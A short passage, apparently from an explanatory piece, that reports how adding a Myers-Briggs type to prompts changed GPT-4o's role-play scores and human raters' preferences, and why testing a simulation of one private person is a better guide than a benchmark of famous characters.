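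Peng and Chen also found that GPT-4o's score for nameless characters rose from 2.80 to 2.98 when the prompt included a Myers-Briggs personality type. The type came from the model's own answers to a questionnaire it completed in character, so it added no new facts about the character. Including it may have helped the model use the description, or it may have encouraged more vivid acting, which the scoring model scored higher. Two psychology students who compared replies for Harry Potter characters also preferred the versions with a type, but they often disagreed (kappa was 0.42 on one task and 0.31 on the other).

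A simulation of Ruth can't draw on such memories, so in this respect a test on one private volunteer is a better guide to how well it would work than a benchmark with dozens of well-known characters.
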